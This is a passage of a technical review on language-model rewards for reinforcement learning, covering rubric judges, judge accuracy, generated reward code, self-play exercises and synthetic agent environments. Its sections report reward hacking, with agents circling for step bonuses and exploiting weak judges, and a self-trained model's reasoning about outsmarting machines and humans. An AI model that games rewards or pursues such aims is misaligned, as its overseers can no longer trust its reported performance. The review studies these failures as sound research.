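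One study compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model. Only asking the model for comparisons worked in all four domains, which ranged from web tasks to robot control. Asking it for a numerical score did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Measuring the similarity between an observation and a written goal performed worst overall. The results of having the model write the reward as code depended on whether the environment exposed variables that the code could read.

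A judge still needs some familiarity with the scenes it judges. On a robot task called sweep-into, agents succeeded only 15% of the time when trained on rewards from PaliGemma, a model that takes images as input. PaliGemma described scenes from this task badly. Training it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o improved the agents considerably, and the model lost little of its general knowledge. Training it to output robot actions directly, by contrast, erased that knowledge.

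The researchers also tried to replace Motif's division by N³ with an instruction. They showed the judge pairs of short sequences and told it to avoid repetitive ones. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the judge kept labelling fresh data during training. Performance collapsed when the labels were collected beforehand, probably because the policy kept changing while the labels stayed the same. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended on the current observation alone, since a single observation cannot show whether the agent is repeating itself.

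### From chat models to rubrics

People were the first judges in this kind of training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train agents to play Atari games. The same approach later became central to training chatbots, with people comparing replies instead of game clips. Because human comparisons are expensive, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used feedback from a language model in 2022 to make a chatbot less harmful. Other groups adopted the method, calling it reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Motif applied it to games.

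A single preference or score says little about what is wrong with a long answer. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers turned to rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for one particular task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. A judge model checks each criterion j, giving c_j = 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

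reward = Σ w_j c_j ÷ Σ w_j

An essential criterion has weight 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If an answer meets an essential criterion, misses an important one and avoids a pitfall, its reward is (1.0 + 0.9) ÷ (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.73. In another version, which worked best overall, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, without the formula.

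In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
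| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric raised the judge's score by about 8 points, as did adding a reference answer, which gives the judge outside information. Adding both raised the score by 12 points.

In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the improvement on HealthBench may reflect what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this problem. Training with rubrics beat training with direct scores by a relative margin of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

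For agents, a rubric can cover the whole rollout. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* averages the share of subgoals the agent completed and the share of necessary questions it asked the user. Any forbidden action, such as rebooting a system during a database repair, sets the reward to 0. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and asks one of two necessary questions gets (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with these rewards, plus some mathematics and search problems, its score on a set of airline service tasks rose from 15.0% to 34.5%. That test compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so no judge model could inflate the result. Training on the mathematics and search problems alone raised the score to 22.0%. The rest of the gain came from the new tasks, the simulated tools and the rubrics together, and the experiment doesn't separate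 their effects.

Rubrics can also complement tests that run code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model writes criteria for a specific software project, and a grader applies them to a proposed change without running it. The scores agreed with the project's real tests, and the grading also revealed unnecessary edits and neglected special cases in changes that passed those tests. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

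### How often the graders are right

Some projects train on a judge's rewards without measuring its accuracy, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) acknowledges doing. Projects that do measure it often report reassuring figures. In the best of several configurations, the judge in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) matched human labels on 89% to 90% of 296 phone-operating rollouts. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge of tool-using agents agreed with people on 81% to 89% of 100 rollouts, depending on the quality being judged.

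A percentage like this can hide a nearly useless judge if most cases have the same answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language model with a program that checks whether an agent's answer rests on what its tools returned. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 rollouts. But the program accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so two graders rejecting answers at random at these rates would agree on

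0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75.4%

of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. The figures also imply that about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted had failed the program's check. They do not show which of the two was wrong.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, avoided this problem with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on unsatisfied ones. Guessing gives 50%. They collected 2,458 human-labelled checks on research reports and on coding agents' rollouts, and tested 18 models, including these:

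| Judge | Research reports | Coding rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

The best models came close to the human annotators, and stronger models have appeared since. Small models did well on reports but much worse on coding rollouts, which were about seven times as long. This drop matters because training requires so many judgements that researchers are tempted to use small, cheap judges.

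The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of criteria in a rubric. If a judge is right 89% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it gets all ten criteria of a rubric right in about a third of cases. One error shifts a weighted average only slightly, but under a rule like the one in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, the agent loses the whole reward if the judge wrongly reports a single forbidden action.

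The wording of the prompt matters here, as it did in Motif. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding rollouts, while Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, lost 9.2. Checking four or five criteria in one call saved money but lowered every judge's accuracy on coding, often by more than 10 points. Taking a majority of three to five votes helped, though it could not correct errors that a judge makes every time. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across repeated runs, but this measures its consistency rather than how many of its verdicts were right.

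A judge also needs to see the right evidence. The experiment in *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted faults into correct rollouts of a simulated support desk. Some faults left the final reply unchanged, so a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply could not tell these rollouts from the correct ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct rollouts just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct rollouts. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that some criteria require a judge to open files or recompute a figure from its inputs, because a text summary of the work leaves out the necessary detail.

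How this affects the trained agent depends on how weak the judge is. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three judges led to policies of similar quality. One, a Claude Sonnet model, rewarded longer answers, and more of the trained model's replies hit the length limit. Another, Qwen3-235B, gave all-pass or all-fail grades to fewer groups of rollouts, which gives GRPO more training signal.

Agreement varies much more among cheap judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several with the majority vote of a panel of three leading models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62% in medicine, and in nearly all its errors it passed an answer on a criterion that the panel said the answer failed. The panel itself agreed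 with human graders about as well as people agree with one another. These rates are for answers from a model that had not been trained against the judge, and agents trained against a weak judge learn to exploit its errors.

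## Can a language model write the reward function as code?

Motif's judge compared the messages that NetHack prints. A robot simulator prints no such messages, but it stores the exact position and speed of every joint and object, and a language model can write a short program that computes a reward from these numbers. The program takes almost no compute to run, even with thousands of simulated robots practising at once. A person can also read it and look for the faulty line.

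Engineers normally write reward functions by hand. They add intermediate rewards to guide the agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance, a practice known as reward shaping. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023), which automates this work, cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

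Eureka automates the trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and the actions, without any existing reward code.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The system trains a separate policy with PPO on each working function, then scores each policy with a success measure that people wrote in advance.
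4. It turns the best candidate's training run into text, listing the success measure and the value of every term in the reward at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the best function together with this summary and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of up to 16 training runs, so a single task can take 400 training runs.

One of the paper's examples rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. After some revisions, the function was:

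reward = 0.5 × exp(−30 × rotation error) + 0.3 × exp(−10 × fingertip distance) − 0.2 × spin penalty

An earlier version used 20 instead of 30 in the first exponential. At a rotation error of 0.05, the change to 30 lowers that term from 0.37 to 0.22, so the agent gains more by eliminating the remaining error. The spin penalty, as printed, starts when the object's rotation speed passes 0.5, then shrinks as the object spins faster. It equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is close to 1 just above the threshold and only 0.08 at a speed of 1. An engineer would be unlikely to intend this, but Eureka selects reward functions by how well they train agents.

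The summary in step 4 helps because a success score alone doesn't show which reward term is at fault. Giving GPT-4 only the success measure lowered the average score on nine standard robot tasks by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on all nine of these tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. The paper reports that Eureka outperformed experts on 83% of tasks, which equals these 24 of 29, so the figure seems to include ties. The PPO settings had been tuned to the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts, but Eureka benefited from having chosen its function from hundreds of candidates using the same success measure that decided the comparison.

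### What the search depends on

Eureka can only start once someone has written the success measure. This is easy for moving a cube to a target but much harder for walking with a natural gait. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove this requirement in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. In their system, a language model devises the success measures from a plain description of the robot and its goal. The system did about as well as Eureka or better, but the average candidate reward function failed, so it needed several runs to find a good one.

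The training runs also take a lot of compute. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one round of such a search took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. At that rate, Eureka's 25 rounds would take about a day for each new task.

Discarding candidate reward functions before training saves runs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, count how many functions in a batch contain each term. If a term appears in 12 of 16 functions, its uncertainty is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. The system drops functions that repeat the same terms and uses more of its trials on functions with unusual terms. A standard optimisation program sets the numerical weights, which it does better than a language model.

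*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward functions found so far, because Eureka builds only on the latest round and can lose a good function if that round goes badly. On six robot tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where 0 is training on the bare success signal and 1 is training on the human-written reward. Most of this gap comes from one cabinet-opening task, where the human-written reward achieved only 0.12, so R2E's perfect 1.0 counts as 8.1 on the scale. On the other five tasks, R2E averaged about 1.36 and Eureka about 1.13.

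*Text2Reward*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), relies on a person's feedback instead of a success measure. GPT-4 reads a compact Python description of the environment and writes a reward function. The system runs the code to catch errors, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watches videos of the policy and describes what is wrong. In one case, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, and the robot lay the wrong way up until a comment specified which side should face up. Without such comments, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

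### When a single attempt fails

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how generated rewards go wrong, using experiments that needed much less compute. The experiments covered nine MiniGrid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks, mostly with ten random seeds each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards, and PPO agents trained on them for 3,000 rollouts in MiniGrid.

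In the one-shot condition, Haiku wrote one function and training began. In the refined condition, an agent first practised for 500 rollouts. Haiku then received its own code, the success rate, the average reward, automatic warnings about likely faults and a list of common mistakes, and it rewrote the function. This could happen up to three times. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the environments:

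| Environment | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |

Generated rewards helped most in puzzles that an unaided agent almost never solves but that have clear intermediate steps, such as DoorKey-8×8, a larger version of the key-and-door puzzle. They were more likely to do harm where the agent already reached the goal fairly often. In LavaGap, where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap, one-shot code cut the success rate by 26 points. In FourRooms, a navigation puzzle, no shaped reward beat the plain one, and the human-written reward did worst.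 The robot arm was an exception, since it improved even though it already performed well.

The one-shot average for DoorKey-8×8 combines success rates that were mostly near 0 or 100%, depending almost entirely on which function Haiku wrote. When Wang and colleagues trained agents repeatedly on the same function, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points when they kept the training seed fixed and changed the function.

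### Rewards for walking in circles

One of the DoorKey-8×8 functions added 0.02 for every forward step. Its agent collected plenty of reward but solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time, because it had learned to walk in circles. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever is worth

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

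Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1 and ends the rollout, so the agent collects no more bonuses. Even an agent right in front of the goal can therefore get more reward by walking away. With a limit of 500 steps, walking is still worth 1.99, or about 1.33 if the agent has to spend a third of its actions turning. At this discount, any bonus above 0.01 per step can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

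Another function gave sensible one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. By the same formula, the reward for holding the key could total up to 1.0, more than twice the other two rewards combined. Agents succeeded 29% of the time in the first practice run. Haiku then replaced the per-step reward with one for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Two revisions later, a fully trained agent reached 99%.

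The second common fault was misreading the interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns left, 1 turns right and 2 moves forward, but some functions treated these numbers as compass directions. Others read variables that the environment doesn't provide. Listing every action and variable in the prompt fixed this, and none of the functions used in the experiment contained an invalid action number or an undocumented variable.

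Robot tasks have a subtler version of the problem, in which a reward term sounds relevant but doesn't lead to success. When the task was to open a pair of scissors, a language model wrote a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent collected it by holding them slightly open without finishing the task. Yang, Tong and colleagues found this kind of exploitation in 10.4% of Eureka's functions across 20 robot-hand tasks. Another 21.2% gave the agent no useful signal.

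They also tested rewards on recordings of people steering a real robot through three tasks. Reward functions written without trial runs gave the successful recording a higher average reward in only 54% of pairs of successful and failed recordings, little better than guessing. The researchers' own method first trains agents on 14 tasks with many different reward weights to measure which terms affect success. With these measurements in the prompt, the language model wrote rewards for six new tasks that led to 85% success on average. When the model had to infer the same relationships from the task description, success was 9%. The model can identify which quantities are relevant to lifting a pot or opening scissors, but it seems to need data from the simulator to determine which ones are safe to reward.

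### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, which Zhang and colleagues used with their library of goals, rules out reward flooding by design. The agent receives an extra γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential φ estimates how promising a state is. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.99 and that φ is 0 at the start and 0.3 with the key in hand. Picking up the key gives 0.99 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.297. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.3, or −0.297 after discounting by one step, so the two cancel exactly. Each step spent holding the key gives −0.003. The agent therefore can't gain extra reward by repeating a loop, as it can with the bonus for forward steps.

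Summed over a whole rollout, these rewards cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states. The best policy therefore stays the same if the final state has potential 0. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives a short proof of this for undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

The final state must have a potential of 0. In LavaGap, a natural potential would rise as the agent approaches the goal. If a lava square near the goal kept a potential of 0.5, an agent could rush into the lava and keep most of the shaping reward it had collected. With a final potential of 0, it loses that reward on the last step. An agent that reaches the goal loses it too, but also receives the task reward.

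The potential doesn't have to be correct, and it can even change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this freedom to improve the potential throughout training. The task reward still has to be correct, as the faulty Oracle check in NetHack showed.

Haiku's rewards had no such guarantee. They left out the discount term and sometimes included penalties for standing still. A one-time bonus is much safer than a bonus for every step, but it can still make a detour worthwhile for the agent.

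### How much does refinement add?

The increase from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 after refinement could come from Haiku learning from its mistakes, or from the additional practice, additional attempts and better instructions that refinement also involved. Wang and colleagues tested those three separately.

Extra training explains little of the gain from refinement. Refinement used up to 4,500 rollouts in total, and agents trained for 4,500 rollouts without refinement reached 4.7% with no shaping and 57.9% with one-shot rewards.

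Making several attempts explains more of the improvement. When Haiku wrote three reward functions independently and the system kept the one that did best in a short trial, success on DoorKey-8×8 was 92.3%. On KeyCorridor, this method reached 60.1% and refinement reached 86.7%, but ten seeds were too few to confirm the difference. In another experiment, a small Eureka-like search with the same number of model calls and rollouts as refinement had a higher average on both puzzles, again without a clear statistical difference.

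The instructions given to Haiku had a large effect on success. When it saw only the success rate and average reward before each rewrite, without the warnings or the list of common mistakes, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The list is the same for every task, so a designer could include it in the first prompt.

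Wang and colleagues then did so, and added the complete description of the interface. They also tried two stronger models. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, one-shot | DoorKey-8×8, refined | KeyCorridor, one-shot | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

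Refinement had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It probably helps in some cases, though by much less than the first results suggested. Haiku's 86.7% on KeyCorridor looks especially unreliable, since a rerun of the original procedure with five seeds gave only 55.2%.

For most purposes, it makes sense to document the interface fully, warn the model about per-step bonuses and test several functions before choosing one. This is also cheap in an environment like MiniGrid, where calling the model for the whole comparison in the table cost about $9.49.

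The automatic warnings could also mislead the model. One warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always 0, while rewards were around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared after every practice run, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, agents with refined rewards scored 525, while agents trained for the same number of rollouts on the ordinary reward scored 882.

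### Watching what the policy does

Even a correct success rate doesn't measure how the agent succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package and pushing it to a target. Eureka found a reward that led the robot to throw the package there. The throw counted as a success, so nothing in the score indicated that the reward needed changing.

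RDA follows the same cycle as Eureka but adds a model that can process video. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box. After each training run, it processes recordings of the policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The candidate with the highest average goes into the next round. In one round, GPT-5 detected that the robot was pushing the box with its torso. It rewrote the code to multiply the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the robot got no reward for pushing unless both hands touched the box.

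On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for those trained on human-written rewards. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's but far above the 0.08 from human-written rewards. On 12 simpler table-top tasks, RDA and Eureka performed about equally well, so watching the robot matters most when there are several ways to complete a task.

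In an experiment on two of the tasks, the package and the charger insertion, most of the improvement in the instruction score came from the videos. Adding video analysis to a version of Eureka that reused its best earlier policy raised the score from 0.35 to 0.82. Then dividing the instruction into subtasks raised it only to 0.84, but increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0.

These instruction scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy. RDA had selected its rewards with a very similar score, so part of its lead may reflect what such models tend to rate highly. Ratings from people would be stronger evidence. RDA still needs a full training run for every candidate. With one candidate per round instead of eight, the success rate on the two tasks fell from 1.0 to 0.20.

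A model that can diagnose a failure from images can also improve a robot's behavior without a reward function. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) had a coding agent write the robot's control program directly, look at images from each attempt and rewrite the program before the next one. This approach needs one attempt per revision, whereas Eureka needs a batch of training runs. It reached 100% success on two simulated manipulation tasks and 91% on a third, stacking cubes. In the stacking task, the agent correctly identified that the gripper was touching the target cube, but it never found a way to place the other cube without that contact. Kumar expects reinforcement learning to reach higher performance on tasks where large-scale practice is possible.

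## Can a language model write the tasks and the practice environments?

Eureka and similar systems write rewards for tasks that people have chosen, in simulators that people have built. An agent that is itself a language model needs thousands of tasks, each with a program for the agent to act in and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Engineers build these slowly. For example, τ²-bench, a popular test of customer service agents, has only three environments. A language model can write tasks and environment code far faster, but some of its output will be wrong, impossible to solve or nearly identical to earlier output.

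### A model that sets its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming exercises it wrote itself. People supplied no problems or answers, apart from one trivial program that returns its input. The model writes exercises as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Practice in both roles updates the same parameters.

Each exercise has a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and a code executor (an ordinary Python interpreter) runs the program to get the output. The answer is therefore correct even if the model could not have worked it out. Hiding different parts of an exercise gives three types:

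- Deduction. The solver receives the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction. The solver receives the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- Induction. The solver receives half of a set of input-output pairs with a short description, and writes a program that must also fit the other half.

The executor rejects programs that crash, use packages that could damage the system or give different outputs when run twice. An exercise can pass these checks and still be too easy or too hard to learn from, so the proposer also gets a reward for difficulty. The solver attempts each exercise several times, and its average success rate r̄ determines the reward:

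proposer's reward = 1 − r̄ if r̄ is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r̄ is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer receives 0.75. If it succeeds in six, the proposer receives 0.25.

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for exercises that the solver almost never gets right. One success in eight earns 0.875. Chance makes such exercises less attractive, because a very hard one will often produce no success at all and earn nothing. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

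(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is only 0.07 for exercises that the solver has a 1% chance of getting right (p = 0.01). The expected reward is highest when the solver gets the exercise right about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.26).

The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The coding version practised only on code, but its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 across three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 across six mathematics tests. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best competing model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems but had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. In the fairer comparison, where Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it reached 46.8 with its self-written exercises, close to the competitor's 48.6 but below it.

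Larger coding models gained more overall. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points, the 7-billion one by 10.2 and a 14-billion one by 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems.

Training the proposer contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver and prompted it for exercises, the general version scored 45.4, 1.4 points lower than when both roles were trained. Removing earlier exercises from the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3 points. The prompt normally includes several of these with an instruction to write something different, so variety may matter more than precisely tuned difficulty.

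The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. A few such passages don't establish that the model had this goal. But a code executor checks only answers, so it wouldn't detect a problem in the reasoning behind them.

### Does self-play add new abilities?

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared two coding models before and after training with Absolute Zero. They measured pass@k, the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. After training, the models did better at small k and slightly worse at large k, though the difference at large k was not statistically significant.

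We would expect this pattern if training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (pass@64) is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 becomes ten times as high, but pass@64 only rises from 96% to almost 100%.

Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions outside the range of the starting model. In practice this limit is less strict than it sounds, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. Practice on easier exercises could therefore raise the probability of solutions that the model almost never produced at first. Experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters can't rule that out for larger models or longer training.

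The exercises got harder as training progressed. In a test on 800 deduction exercises from different stages of training, the 7-billion-parameter models attempted each exercise eight times. They succeeded less often on exercises from later stages and gave longer answers.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It fell during training, so the outputs became more predictable, though the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's. In the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy remained higher when the proposer wasn't trained. Falling entropy is only an indirect sign of shrinking variety, since a model can phrase exercises predictably and still write different ones.

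Rewards vary most when the success rate, r̄, is 50%, so Chae and colleagues tried a proposer reward that peaks there, 1 − 2|r̄ − 0.5|. This reward lowered the final validation accuracy by 2%.

### Keeping the tasks varied

A language model asked only for varied tasks tends to repeat a few familiar patterns. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing some features of each task at random before the model writes it. In these tool-calling tasks, the agent receives a request, such as booking a flight, and a list of available tools. It must choose the right tool and fill in its arguments.

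For each task, a program randomly picks a subject area, a type of conversation, the number of tools available and the number of tool calls in the answer, then puts these features in the prompt of the model that writes the tasks. Another program later removes near-duplicates by comparing requests, tools and answers. Each round starts with 10,000 candidate tasks and keeps 2,000, balanced across subject areas and levels of difficulty. Acikgoz and colleagues did not test the method without the random features, so it is unknown how much those features contribute.

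Tool-R0 has no code executor to supply the right answer, so the generator writes it. The system checks that the chosen tool is on the list of available tools, that no required argument is missing and that the argument values appear in the request. It then keeps tasks where the solver's attempts are consistent with the generator's answer. This consistency is weaker evidence of a correct answer than running a program, because the generator and the solver start as copies of the same model.

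For difficulty, the generator receives the full reward if the solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time, and gradually less outside this range. The table compares this with the other two difficulty rewards, assuming eight attempts per task:

| Solver's successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Reward peaking at 50% | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
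| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

A success rate measured over only eight attempts is a rough estimate. Tool-R0's wide plateau prevents one lucky or unlucky attempt from reducing a task's reward. Replacing the gradual decline with a sharp cut-off lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, nearly as much as removing the difficulty reward altogether (4.3 points).

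A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 24.9% to 47.8% on average across five tool-calling tests. It reached 43.6% to 46.1% when Acikgoz and colleagues trained it on four existing datasets instead. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family started higher, at 44.0%, and gained only 4.5 points.

Training the generator mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. The smaller model's accuracy was 41.7% with an untrained generator, and only 30.4% when one set of parameters served both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the two roles pull the parameters in conflicting directions, which might be a bigger problem for such a small model. The smaller models also stopped improving after about three rounds, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five.

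### Building an environment from code

Exercises like these end with a single response. An agent working for an online shop may need to find an order, change it and then deal with the consequences, so its environment has to keep track of what it has done. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the Agent World Model pipeline generates such environments. GPT-5 does most of the writing, in five stages:

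1. Scenarios. Starting from 100 popular website names, GPT-5 proposes more services of the same kind. Filters remove near-duplicates and services that mainly display information, such as news sites. A limit on each category prevents online shops from taking over the collection.
2. Tasks. GPT-5 writes ten specific tasks for each scenario, with details such as names and product numbers filled in. The tasks come before the environment because they determine what it must be able to do, much as requirements do in ordinary software development.
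3. Database. GPT-5 designs the tables that the tasks need and fills them with sample records. An average environment has about 18 tables and 129 records.
4. Tool interface. GPT-5 first specifies the tools, then writes about 2,000 lines of Python to implement them. There are 35 tools on average, and the agent can read or change the database only through them.
5. Verification. GPT-5 writes code for each task that compares the database before and after a rollout.

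The pipeline runs the generated code and returns any error message to GPT-5, which tries to fix the code up to five times. Most components worked on the first attempt. The whole process produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks and cost about $57 per 100 environments.

The reward depends on both the verification code and GPT-5, which judges the rollout with the code's findings in hand. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. Wang and colleagues combined the code with a judge because generated environments sometimes malfunction, and a fixed rule could then mark a correct rollout as a failure.

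### Results outside the generated environments

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of the environments. They then tested them on BFCLv3, which measures tool calling, on the customer service conversations of τ²-bench and on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 making up the environment's responses instead of code computing them. The table gives scores in per cent:

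| Test | Model size | Before training | GPT-5 simulation | Coded environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
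| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

The coded environments led to the best score in all nine rows, though some margins are tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks. If that is its size, the scores of the 4-billion-parameter models differ by one task.

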